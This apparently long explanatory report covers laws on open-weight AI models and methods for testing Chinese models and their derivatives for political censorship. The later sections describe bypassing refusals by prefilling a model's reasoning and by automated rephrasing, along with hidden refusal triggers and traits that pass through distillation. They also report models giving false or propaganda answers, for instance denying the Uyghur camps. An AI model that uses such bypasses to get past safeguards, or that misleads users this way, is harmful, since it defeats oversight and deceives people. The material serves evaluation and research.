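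Penalties are small for companies of this size. The amendments cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write more detailed rules, which could make the duties stricter.

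Both laws also face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

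### The federal rule on ideological neutrality

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

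The American rule is the Western requirement most like China's Article 4, because it concerns the values in a model's answers, but the two conflict in substance. A model that deflects questions about the Tiananmen protests helps its provider satisfy Article 4 but would have trouble passing any serious test of historical accuracy. The American rule applies only to sales to the government, so a company that sells only to private customers may build in any political values it chooses.

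In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that requires agencies to put both principles into every new solicitation and order for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. The requirement also covers models inside larger software products. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passes these instructions on to the department's purchasing staff.

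At a minimum, the vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar description, user guidance and a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants more may ask whether any training took place outside the United States, in which country, and about any changes made to comply with another government's regulation. For a Chinese model, an honest answer would reveal any training done to satisfy Article 4.

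The vendor may not know the answer, because many agencies buy through resellers and software integrators, and Vought accepts that these firms have less information than the original developer. For a model like Composer 2, Cursor could describe its own training in detail but might know little about why Moonshot's base model answers as it does. Agencies can also ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose its own filters, system prompts and fine-tuning, which may be easier for it to describe.

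Under a footnote to the memorandum, agencies do not have to apply the contractual requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence. They should still set up procedures to check these models against the two principles before use. A vendor that sells an agency an assistant built on Qwen therefore has to accept the neutrality terms, but there is no vendor to bind if the agency's own engineers download the same weights.

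The contractual duty can therefore apply to a derivative model when a vendor sells it to an agency, however many people have modified it. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, but it has no claim on other copies of the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Bans on particular tools

Some laws target files and programs made for a specific crime. Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Making or possessing such images was already illegal in the UK, and Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that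 the new offence targets models that people have optimised to produce them.

The offence comes into force on a day that the Secretary of State sets by regulations. As of late August 2026, the government's legislation website still listed it as not yet in force, though later regulations may have changed that.

A related offence, in section 99 of the same Act, is already in force. Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, often called a "nudification" tool, but not to possess one. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. A defendant has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence.

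That defence is easier for a company that runs a service, because it can filter requests and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights can act only before the release, for instance by removing nude images from the training data. Courts have not yet settled what "all reasonable steps" requires of them.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems designed to generate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's notice specifies that the ban on intimate imagery applies only if the imagery is non-consensual. The bans apply to AI systems, whereas the UK's possession offence can apply to a file that nobody has run.

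A possession offence can still apply after a file is redistributed, because it applies separately to each person who has the file. Suppose someone in another country fine-tunes an image model to produce child abuse material and puts it online anonymously. A duty on the original developer would not help, because the developer did not make this version and cannot withdraw it, and a duty on the person who fine-tuned it cannot be enforced if nobody can identify them. But once section 72 is in force, a man in Leeds who knowingly downloads the file commits an offence, as does a friend he sends it to, and prosecutors do not have to trace the file to its maker.

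The wording also fits the way people modify models. An adapter made for this purpose is itself a "thing", even though it is useless without a lawful base model. Quantising a model would not change what someone had adapted it to do. A merged model would be harder to classify, since it might have many uses and only some of the prohibited ability.

The offence works only because its target is narrow. It covers things "made or adapted" for creating the images, so an ordinary image model is not covered merely because it lacks a safeguard against misuse. People have a defence if they prove that they did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. Hosts that store users' files are exempt if they did not know what the file was and remove it promptly when they find out. The government can also authorise organisations to hold such models for testing, according to the *Crime and Policing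 Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence applies to UK nationals and companies acting abroad, but not to a foreigner who keeps the file outside the UK.

A legislature could not easily use the same method to preserve a safeguard in general-purpose models. It would have to criminalise possession of an ordinary model whose refusals somebody has weakened, and many people who hold one would not know it had been changed. Police can recognise a model built to make abuse images from its name, advertising or output, but they would need careful testing to establish whether a model has lost its safeguard against weapons advice.

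| Rule | What it requires | Who is bound | Does it reach a modified copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 4 | Content that upholds socialist values | Providers and users of services for the mainland public | Yes, if someone uses the copy for such a service |
| EU, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative; partly waived for open source | The provider that places the model on the EU market | Only after a very large modification, and then only for the changes |
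| EU, models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The provider, whatever the licence | Rarely, because most modifiers do not become providers |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act from January 2027 | Published risk framework, disclosures, incident reports | Developers that train frontier models | Not normally, unless the modifier is itself a frontier developer |
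| US procurement memorandum | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | Agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Yes, if an agency buys it; a free download needs only a check |
| UK, section 72, not in force as of August 2026 | No making, possessing or supplying of child abuse image generators | Anyone in the UK, and UK nationals and companies abroad | Yes, if someone made or adapted the copy for that purpose |

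## How to test whether a political restriction is in the weights

Developers seldom document political training, so a company that holds a copy of a Chinese model can find out whether it has political restrictions only by testing it. A sound test has four steps. The tester runs the weights without the developer's serving layer, sends matched requests that differ only in the country they name, repeats them in several languages, and scores evasions and official talking points as well as refusals. Skipping any step leads to a predictable error.

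### Run the weights alone

A restriction seen in the developer's app may come from a separate filter rather than the model's weights. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in March 2025, asking each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between server and browser. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent the model's answer, which named Xi Jinping, and a filter then replaced it on the page with a content warning.

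Filters of this kind blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once on Baidu's service, 117 on Kimi, 88 on DeepSeek, 62 on Qwen and 14 on ByteDance's Doubao. None of these filters is included when a model is downloaded. Some are also hard to recognise from outside. Doubao's filter, for example, inserts "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looks just like a trained refusal.

Developers' APIs have filters too. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested twenty models on questions about company annual reports, such as total revenue or cash flow. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own API, but answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through a reseller that passed them to the same Moonshot system. Eight of the refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech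 by Xi. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose filing mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so those were apparently false alarms.

Both routes led to the same model, so the 20 refusals almost certainly came from a filter on Moonshot's API. A bank that ran the weights itself would not encounter them. Refusals were also rare overall, with 18 remaining in Spörer's final data from 23,736 attempts on eight Chinese models, three of which Spörer reached only through resellers. But the study doesn't show that the weights are free of political restrictions, because Spörer did not run any weights locally and a question about revenue doesn't reveal how Kimi would answer one about Tiananmen.

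An app can also make a model that rarely refuses look strict. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 10,030 politically sensitive questions and saw only 13 clear refusals. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* is a good example of the set-up. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body within NIST, the national standards institute. It ran the weights on cloud processors with the developer's recommended settings, then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out configuration errors. That check is worth copying because a badly configured model can produce muddled replies that a scorer mistakes for evasion.

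The model's recommended settings included a system prompt. Someone looking for political restrictions should run the model with and without that prompt, and delete any default instruction from the conversation template. If the model still refuses, the refusal comes from the weights. Renting access from an independent host is easier but gives weaker evidence, because the host may have added filters.

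### Change only the country

Suppose a model refuses to help organise a strike in Guangzhou when its weights are run alone. It may have a political restriction, or it may refuse to help with strikes anywhere. The tester can find out by sending the same request about a strike in Lyon.

For their experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 matched prompts of this kind on eighteen policy topics, such as pension reform and voter identification. Each prompt supported or opposed the government's policy and asked for help with a lawful, nonviolent activity, either organising other people or researching and writing something alone. The team set each request in two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy and two invented towns, changing only the place names and the word for the government. They included the invented towns to check whether naming any place makes a model cautious.

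They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, one from each country. These are the shares of English requests that the models explicitly refused:

| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented towns | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
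| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models refused requests set in China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests set abroad. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and recommended official channels.

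Asking for help with organising others raised the Chinese models' refusals by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government instead of supporting it raised them by 15. Even when the request supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% for acting alone to 53.7% for organising. The difference was only 8 points for apolitical activities such as a charity book drive, so organising alone does not explain most of the increase. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese internet censors, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress attempts to bring people together.

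The resemblance is imperfect, because the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. The models can usually distinguish such criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three labelled the criticism correctly about 95% of the time, and the fourth refused some of the task. A tester who asks only about history would miss the requests that these models refuse most, so the prompts should include practical requests, such as help with a local petition or public meeting.

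Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because models from different countries also differ in their training data, design and developers' other choices, and the experiment can't separate these effects. They also tested whether Chinese models are stricter specifically about politics than about other harmful subjects. They found a gap of 18 points, but with so few models it could easily be chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

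The 86% figure may also include some filtering, because the team counted blocks by the developers' platforms as refusals. The paper includes all the English prompts, so anyone with a copy of the model can run them on the weights alone.

### Ask in several languages

An English-only test can miss a restriction that the developer trained mainly in Chinese, or one that takes a different form in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese models' refusal rates for requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20. But the models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones, for instance by pointing the user to official channels or hedging until the help was useless. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, though it remained smaller than in English.

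The effect also appears in other languages and on topics outside Chinese politics. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit of six models using seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result is a good reason to test a model in every language its customers use.

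### Score what the answer contains

Counting refusals is easy to automate but misses a lot of suppression. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, through its API, to comment on 646 subjects of censored articles. Only 12 requests produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the model's visible reasoning mentioned the subject, but the final answer contained none of its keywords. This measure probably still undercounts suppression, because it would miss an answer that names the subject and then recites the official position.

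Some answers are false, and a program that counts refusals would record them as normal answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) records a Chinese model describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu judged about 22% of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed.

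Other answers steer the user. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when researchers asked Kimi to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, it directed them to an initiative linked to Hong Kong and the mainland. Testers should expect such answers because China's standards call for acceptable answers, not refusals, on some political subjects.

Scoring needs categories for refusals, deflections, official talking points and false statements, and someone who knows the subject has to check a sample. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code every response, and the results closely matched human coders' judgements of 480 responses. Having AI code every response and people check a sample is a workable compromise for a company with thousands of responses to score.

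### What R1dacted found in DeepSeek R1

*R1dacted*, published in May 2025, is the most detailed study of a political restriction in a single open-weight model, R1. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Naseh and colleagues noticed that on sensitive questions it often skipped the reasoning and produced either a patriotic statement or a brief refusal. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The researchers counted both kinds of response as censorship. In their final set of questions, 97.3% of the censored responses were patriotic statements and 2.7% were refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship.

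The team first examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about Chinese politics and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, and most models decline such requests. The set appears to be the one the security company Promptfoo used in January 2025, when The Washington Times (2025) reported its conclusion that DeepSeek adheres strictly to Communist Party restrictions. A high refusal rate on those prompts is poor evidence for that conclusion, which may well be right anyway.

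So the team built a new set of questions. They derived 96 topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent media organisation. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about the topics, and the team extracted many more from Reddit and Twitter posts. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. Then they put the rest to R1 and kept only the 10,030 questions that it censored.

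This last step guaranteed the study's 100% censorship rate in English, because the team had removed every question that R1 answered. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often R1 censors English questions about China.

A second experiment gives a better estimate. The team had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and this time kept them all. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of the topics. The lowest rates were 67% for the Great Leap Forward, 73% for a category covering smog and the Lei Yang case, and 77% for the Dalai Lama. These rates are very high for the released model, but they cover only topics that the team chose because China censors them. R1 would presumably answer most questions about Chinese geography or cooking.

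To compare languages, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. These rates are comparable because R1 received the same questions in each language, although poor translations may account for some of the differences. They cannot be compared with the English rate of 100%, because the set excludes questions that R1 censors only in Chinese. The study therefore cannot show whether R1 is stricter in English or in Chinese. The decline from Chinese to Farsi suggests that the restriction weakens in languages that received less attention in training, as the team proposes.

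DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same questions. The team chose questions that R1 had failed, which exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3. The team also ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud service, not on its own machines. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the restriction entered during R1's later training. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs each censored at most 0.3% of the questions.

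Whether R1 showed signs of censorship depended heavily on the type of task. It showed none when the team asked it to summarise or translate censored articles and Wikipedia pages on the same subjects. A news agency that uses R1 only for translation might never notice a restriction that would quickly be obvious to a school using it to answer history questions. The test should include the tasks that the company plans to give the model.

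A restriction in the weights can also be quite easy to bypass. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary, and obtained full answers to 97.86% of the questions it had censored, which shows that the information was still in the weights. Liu and colleagues used an automated search for alternative wordings on a different set of prompts, and got Chinese models to help with 74.5% of the requests that the models had first refused in English. Testing with ordinary questions shows what ordinary users will see, but reveals little about what a determined user could extract.

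### The US government's tests

CAISI has measured political restrictions in several Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised its first results, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and found the pattern in both English and Chinese.

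The evaluation combined public benchmarks with private ones that CAISI built with academic institutions and other federal agencies, and the political questions appear to be among the private ones. If so, a US government body and its partners chose the questions and decided which statements were misleading, and outsiders cannot check either choice. The government also has an interest in the outcome. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The results are consistent with those of independent researchers, so there is no particular reason to reject them, but the exact ratio depends on questions that may not be neutral.

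A model's test results can depend heavily on the language used. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, which Moonshot released with open weights in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it scored about the same as R1-0528, an updated version of R1 and the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. A company that evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking only in English could reasonably conclude that it had little to worry about, and would miss the higher rate of agreement in Chinese.

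CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report. They can't be compared with *R1dacted* either, because it measures something different. CAISI calculates the average share of talking points that a model's answers agree with, while *R1dacted* measures the share of preselected questions that R1 censored. R1-0528's score of 26% in Chinese therefore doesn't contradict the 99.6% that Naseh and colleagues measured for R1. A flat refusal presumably agrees with no talking points, so it would make a model look less censored on CAISI's scale. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it published results on capability and cost but no censorship score.

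### Do all models restrict political speech?

One objection to this kind of testing is that Western models also refuse political requests. The best evidence for this comes from *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of them, compared with 39% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and 37% for GPT-4o.

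The prompts explain much of this. The team based half of them on tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld, and used a language model to rewrite each one so that its sensitive intent was explicit. The other half adapt a set of prompts about China to six countries. That set appears to be the one on which *R1dacted* found an 83% censorship rate for OpenAI's model. Prompts like these mostly measure how cautious a model is about inflammatory requests.

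Yadav and colleagues tried to separate caution from censorship by asking the models only whether they could answer questions about each topic. They report that Llama 3.1 8B censored 27% of these milder prompts, but that figure is based on only 13% of its replies, because they excluded the other 87% as irrelevant or nonsensical. The model they call "DeepSeek R1" is a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, so its results are weak evidence about R1 itself.

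Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 plainer questions about Chinese politics, based on events that China censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

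GPT-4o refused 37% of the prompts from Yadav and colleagues and none of the questions from Pan and Xu. American models refuse political requests that look harmful, but they generally answer factual questions about a dissident or a protest, which the Chinese models refuse more often.

Pan and Xu also checked whether the Chinese models were weaker or more cautious in general. The difference between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss publicly, so general weakness can't explain all of the difference on sensitive topics. Because Pan and Xu compared existing models at particular moments, they could not isolate the effect of regulation. ChatGLM, the most open of the four Chinese models, predates the Interim Measures, which suggests that regulation may matter, but they note that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They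 reached the models through APIs, so the refusal rates may partly reflect filtering outside the models.

The objection is right that Western models aren't neutral. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of the identical requests set abroad. One possible cause is Chinese propaganda in the training data. Fortune (2026) concludes that this propaganda may also affect Western models, though without evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. They found differences between regions, but also between American models, particularly on progressive values.

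A tester should run at least one Western model on the same prompts as a baseline. If the Chinese model treats China differently from other countries, and the difference is much larger than the baseline model's, the weights very probably contain a political restriction. If both models refuse at similar rates, the prompts are probably just provocative.

### Effects on work that isn't political

A political restriction could also affect tasks such as programming. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, claimed in November 2025 that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when the request contained politically sensitive words. Such side effects are plausible, because when Naseh and colleagues trained a small model to censor questions about Taiwan, it also began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions.

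But irrelevant details of any kind can make a model's code worse. A convincing test would give the model the same programming task with a sensitive place name, an ordinary place name and no place name, repeat each version many times, and have a reviewer check the code without knowing which version produced it. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in security fears, so a company that plans to use DeepSeek for programming should run this comparison on its own tasks before relying on the claim.

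## How to judge whether political restrictions survive in derivatives

Finding a political restriction in Qwen or DeepSeek R1 doesn't show that a model built on it has the same restriction. The tester has to ask the same questions of the derivative and its parent, the model it was made from. If only the derivative is tested and it answers freely, its training may have removed a restriction, or its parent may never have had one. Few published studies make this comparison. Researchers have studied distillation most, but in one count of Hugging Face, about nine in ten Qwen derivatives were fine-tunes or adapters, which build on the original weights.

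### Distillation

DeepSeek trained its six small models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, or roughly 15 to 30 questions. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen. In them the small models, unlike R1, usually wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before they refused or gave a stock reply.

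Another experiment by the same team shows that distillation can pass on a political restriction. The team added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to an existing set of 1,000 distillation examples and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. They then tested the new model on 200 Taiwan questions that were not in its training data. It gave censored answers to 82% of them when trained with 10 added examples, and to 95.5% when trained with 30. When the team replaced R1's patriotic answers with one fixed sentence of refusal, 10 examples raised the rate to 98.5%, perhaps because a single sentence is easier to learn.

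The censorship also spread to questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects. The model scored 84.6% on a mathematics test without the added examples and 81.2% with 30 of them, while its score on a hard science test rose slightly. A company that checked only whether distillation had improved its model's reasoning would not have noticed the censorship.

The two results agree because a student learns to imitate the answers in its training examples. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples presumably included very few answers about Chinese politics, so its students had almost none to imitate. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped in, which would explain the stray refusals about Tiananmen. In the Taiwan experiment, only about 3% of the examples concerned Taiwan, but all of those showed the same behaviour. Because 30 such examples are enough to affect a student, anyone assessing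 a distilled model should ask its developer, who can search the training examples, whether they included the teacher's answers on political subjects.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that one of DeepSeek's six students, the 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama, refused requests on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, even though it had censored only 0.15% of the questions from Naseh and colleagues. The study used a program, rather than a fixed list of questions, to collect subjects that the model described as forbidden, use each one to find related subjects, and then check separately whether the model refused requests about them. The program counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half of the requests about it.

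Both findings could be right, because a program that searches for refusals will find rare ones without measuring how often an ordinary user would meet them. But Rager and colleagues also describe the model repeatedly cutting off its reasoning before a refusal, which Naseh and colleagues hardly ever saw in the students, and that difference is harder to explain. A company using this student should test it on its own questions rather than rely on the low figure.

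### CTGT's test on a finance model

CTGT, a San Francisco company that customises models for regulated industries, published a test in July 2026. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a comparable one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 scores given by humans. CTGT ran the weights itself after a reseller blocked some of the prompts.

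On the core political pairs, DeepSeek scored 45 points lower on the Chinese subjects than on the others. Cyril Gorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* reports that every student stayed within one point of its original model. *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article on the site of the security vendor Penligent, gives figures that imply a change of 1.8 points for the student distilled from DeepSeek, from a gap of 0.43 to one of −1.39. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the change is small and moves away from DeepSeek's behaviour. According to Albergotti, when the student was asked about Uyghur detention camps, it did not repeat DeepSeek's denial but said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

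The student, GPT-OSS, had little opportunity to learn DeepSeek's politics. DeepSeek wrote very little of the training material, and none of the material covered sensitive Chinese subjects. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek supplied a short hint. GPT-OSS then continued in its own words, and the training covered only about the next 100 tokens, or fragments of words. Training a student on a teacher's complete answers exposes it to far more of the teacher's behaviour.

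The study also covers only one pairing of models and one kind of task, and Albergotti notes that it doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models to financial firms, many of which, Gorlla says, hesitate to use anything based on a Chinese model. The models CTGT sells don't use Chinese teachers, but a finding that distillation is safe still helps it sell the technique. The company did publish its prompts, scoring rules and code, so a sceptical bank can repeat the test.

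### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output may inherit its political restrictions even if the training data contains no political subjects. In experiments on "subliminal learning", published in 2025 and summarised by Penligent, researchers prompted a teacher model to prefer a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers, yet a student model trained on the sequences came to prefer the same animal. The effect was reliable only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely related ones, probably because slight regularities in the teacher's output shift a student with nearly identical weights toward the teacher's preference but affect other models differently.

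Refusals can also pass on this way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a Llama 2 model and a Qwen2.5 model to varying degrees, then trained student models on harmless data from each. Tests on 100 prompts from a standard benchmark of harmful requests showed that the altered behaviour had transferred in both cases. With Llama 2, it appeared abruptly once the teacher had been altered strongly enough.

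DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS don't share a base, so this research predicts CTGT's result, as Gorlla acknowledges. The riskier case is a Chinese teacher model whose student started from the same weights. CTGT says it will test a student based on Qwen next. The training method may also matter. Penligent describes a 2026 paper in which the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights rather than just an adapter. Adapters are the most common kind of Qwen derivative, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

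The type of teacher output used to train the student also matters. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), hidden triggers for refusal passed only weakly to students trained on the teacher's written text, but considerably more strongly to students trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Anyone who downloads open weights can extract all of those probabilities, while customers of a closed model usually see little beyond its text.

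The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that student models learn only what their examples contain comes from a blog post, *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026). Conmy had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 ordinary prompts and trained a small Llama model on the answers. The Llama model had been pretrained but never trained to act as a chatbot. A classifier flagged 4 of the 20,000 examples as touching on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them. On 90 questions about such subjects, the student denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before the training.

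Conmy then added 660 questions about China to the training data. With answers from Qwen, the student's denial rate rose to 48%, close to Qwen's own rate of about 44%. With answers from Google's Gemma, the rate fell to about 5%. The political examples had a large effect, as in the Taiwan experiment, but the rate was above zero even without them.

Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen and Llama have different bases, and Conmy doesn't claim to know the cause. Early follow-up work by two other researchers suggests that more general political content in the 20,000 prompts may be responsible, in which case the data wasn't as unrelated as it looked. The experiment also used only one small student model. But a difference in training may well explain why CTGT's experiment had the opposite result. GPT-OSS already had an established way of answering and received short hints about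 finance, while the Llama model first learned to answer questions from Qwen's complete answers.

DeepSeek's six students also learned from complete answers and almost never censored anything, but Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock patriotic replies, while Conmy counted denials of specific facts. A long, reasoned answer that denies an event took place could count as censorship only in Conmy's study. The 0.3% figure is good evidence that DeepSeek's students seldom refuse, but much weaker evidence that their answers are accurate.

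### Fine-tuning for another purpose

Most companies that modify a Chinese model want it to speak another language or handle a particular kind of work, and have no special interest in its politics. This is the commonest case, and researchers have published very little about it. The best study is by Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, who identified 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of the Qwen derivatives alongside 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. The 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to accompany China's safety requirements. These are the shares of questions that each model refused or hedged on:

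| Models | Refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| Nine original Qwen models | 29.7% to 67.0% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models | 0% to 21.3% |

Ito and Takaguchi report an average of 11.7% for the derivatives and 40.7% for the Chinese models, but the most useful finding is how much the derivatives differed from one another. Two showed no sign of the restriction on this measure, while derivative D scored within the range of the original Qwen models. All four had received further pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain the difference.

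One possible explanation is which version of the original model the developer started from. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models in two versions, one only pretrained and one also trained to chat. A developer who started from the first would not inherit refusals that Alibaba added in chat training. But the first version may not be neutral either, because Conmy found a good deal of censorship in the pretrained-only version of Qwen3.5-9B. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the names of the four derivatives, so readers can't look up which version each company used or compare a derivative with its own parent. A score of 0% also might not mean that training removed anything, since Baichuan 7B, one of the original Chinese models, scored 0% too.

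The scoring could both undercount and overcount political restrictions. It searched for phrases such as "I cannot answer", so it would miss an answer that repeats the official line. Derivative C stated that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", and derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither reply, at least in translation, contains any of the listed phrases. Many of the questions also invite refusal from any cautious model, such as one about how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. The team asked every question in Chinese, but most customers of a Japanese model would write in Japanese, where refusal rates could be higher or lower.

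According to Ito and Takaguchi, some of the Japanese derivatives are officially registered as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects. A ministry or bank that saw that label might not think to test for Chinese political restrictions.

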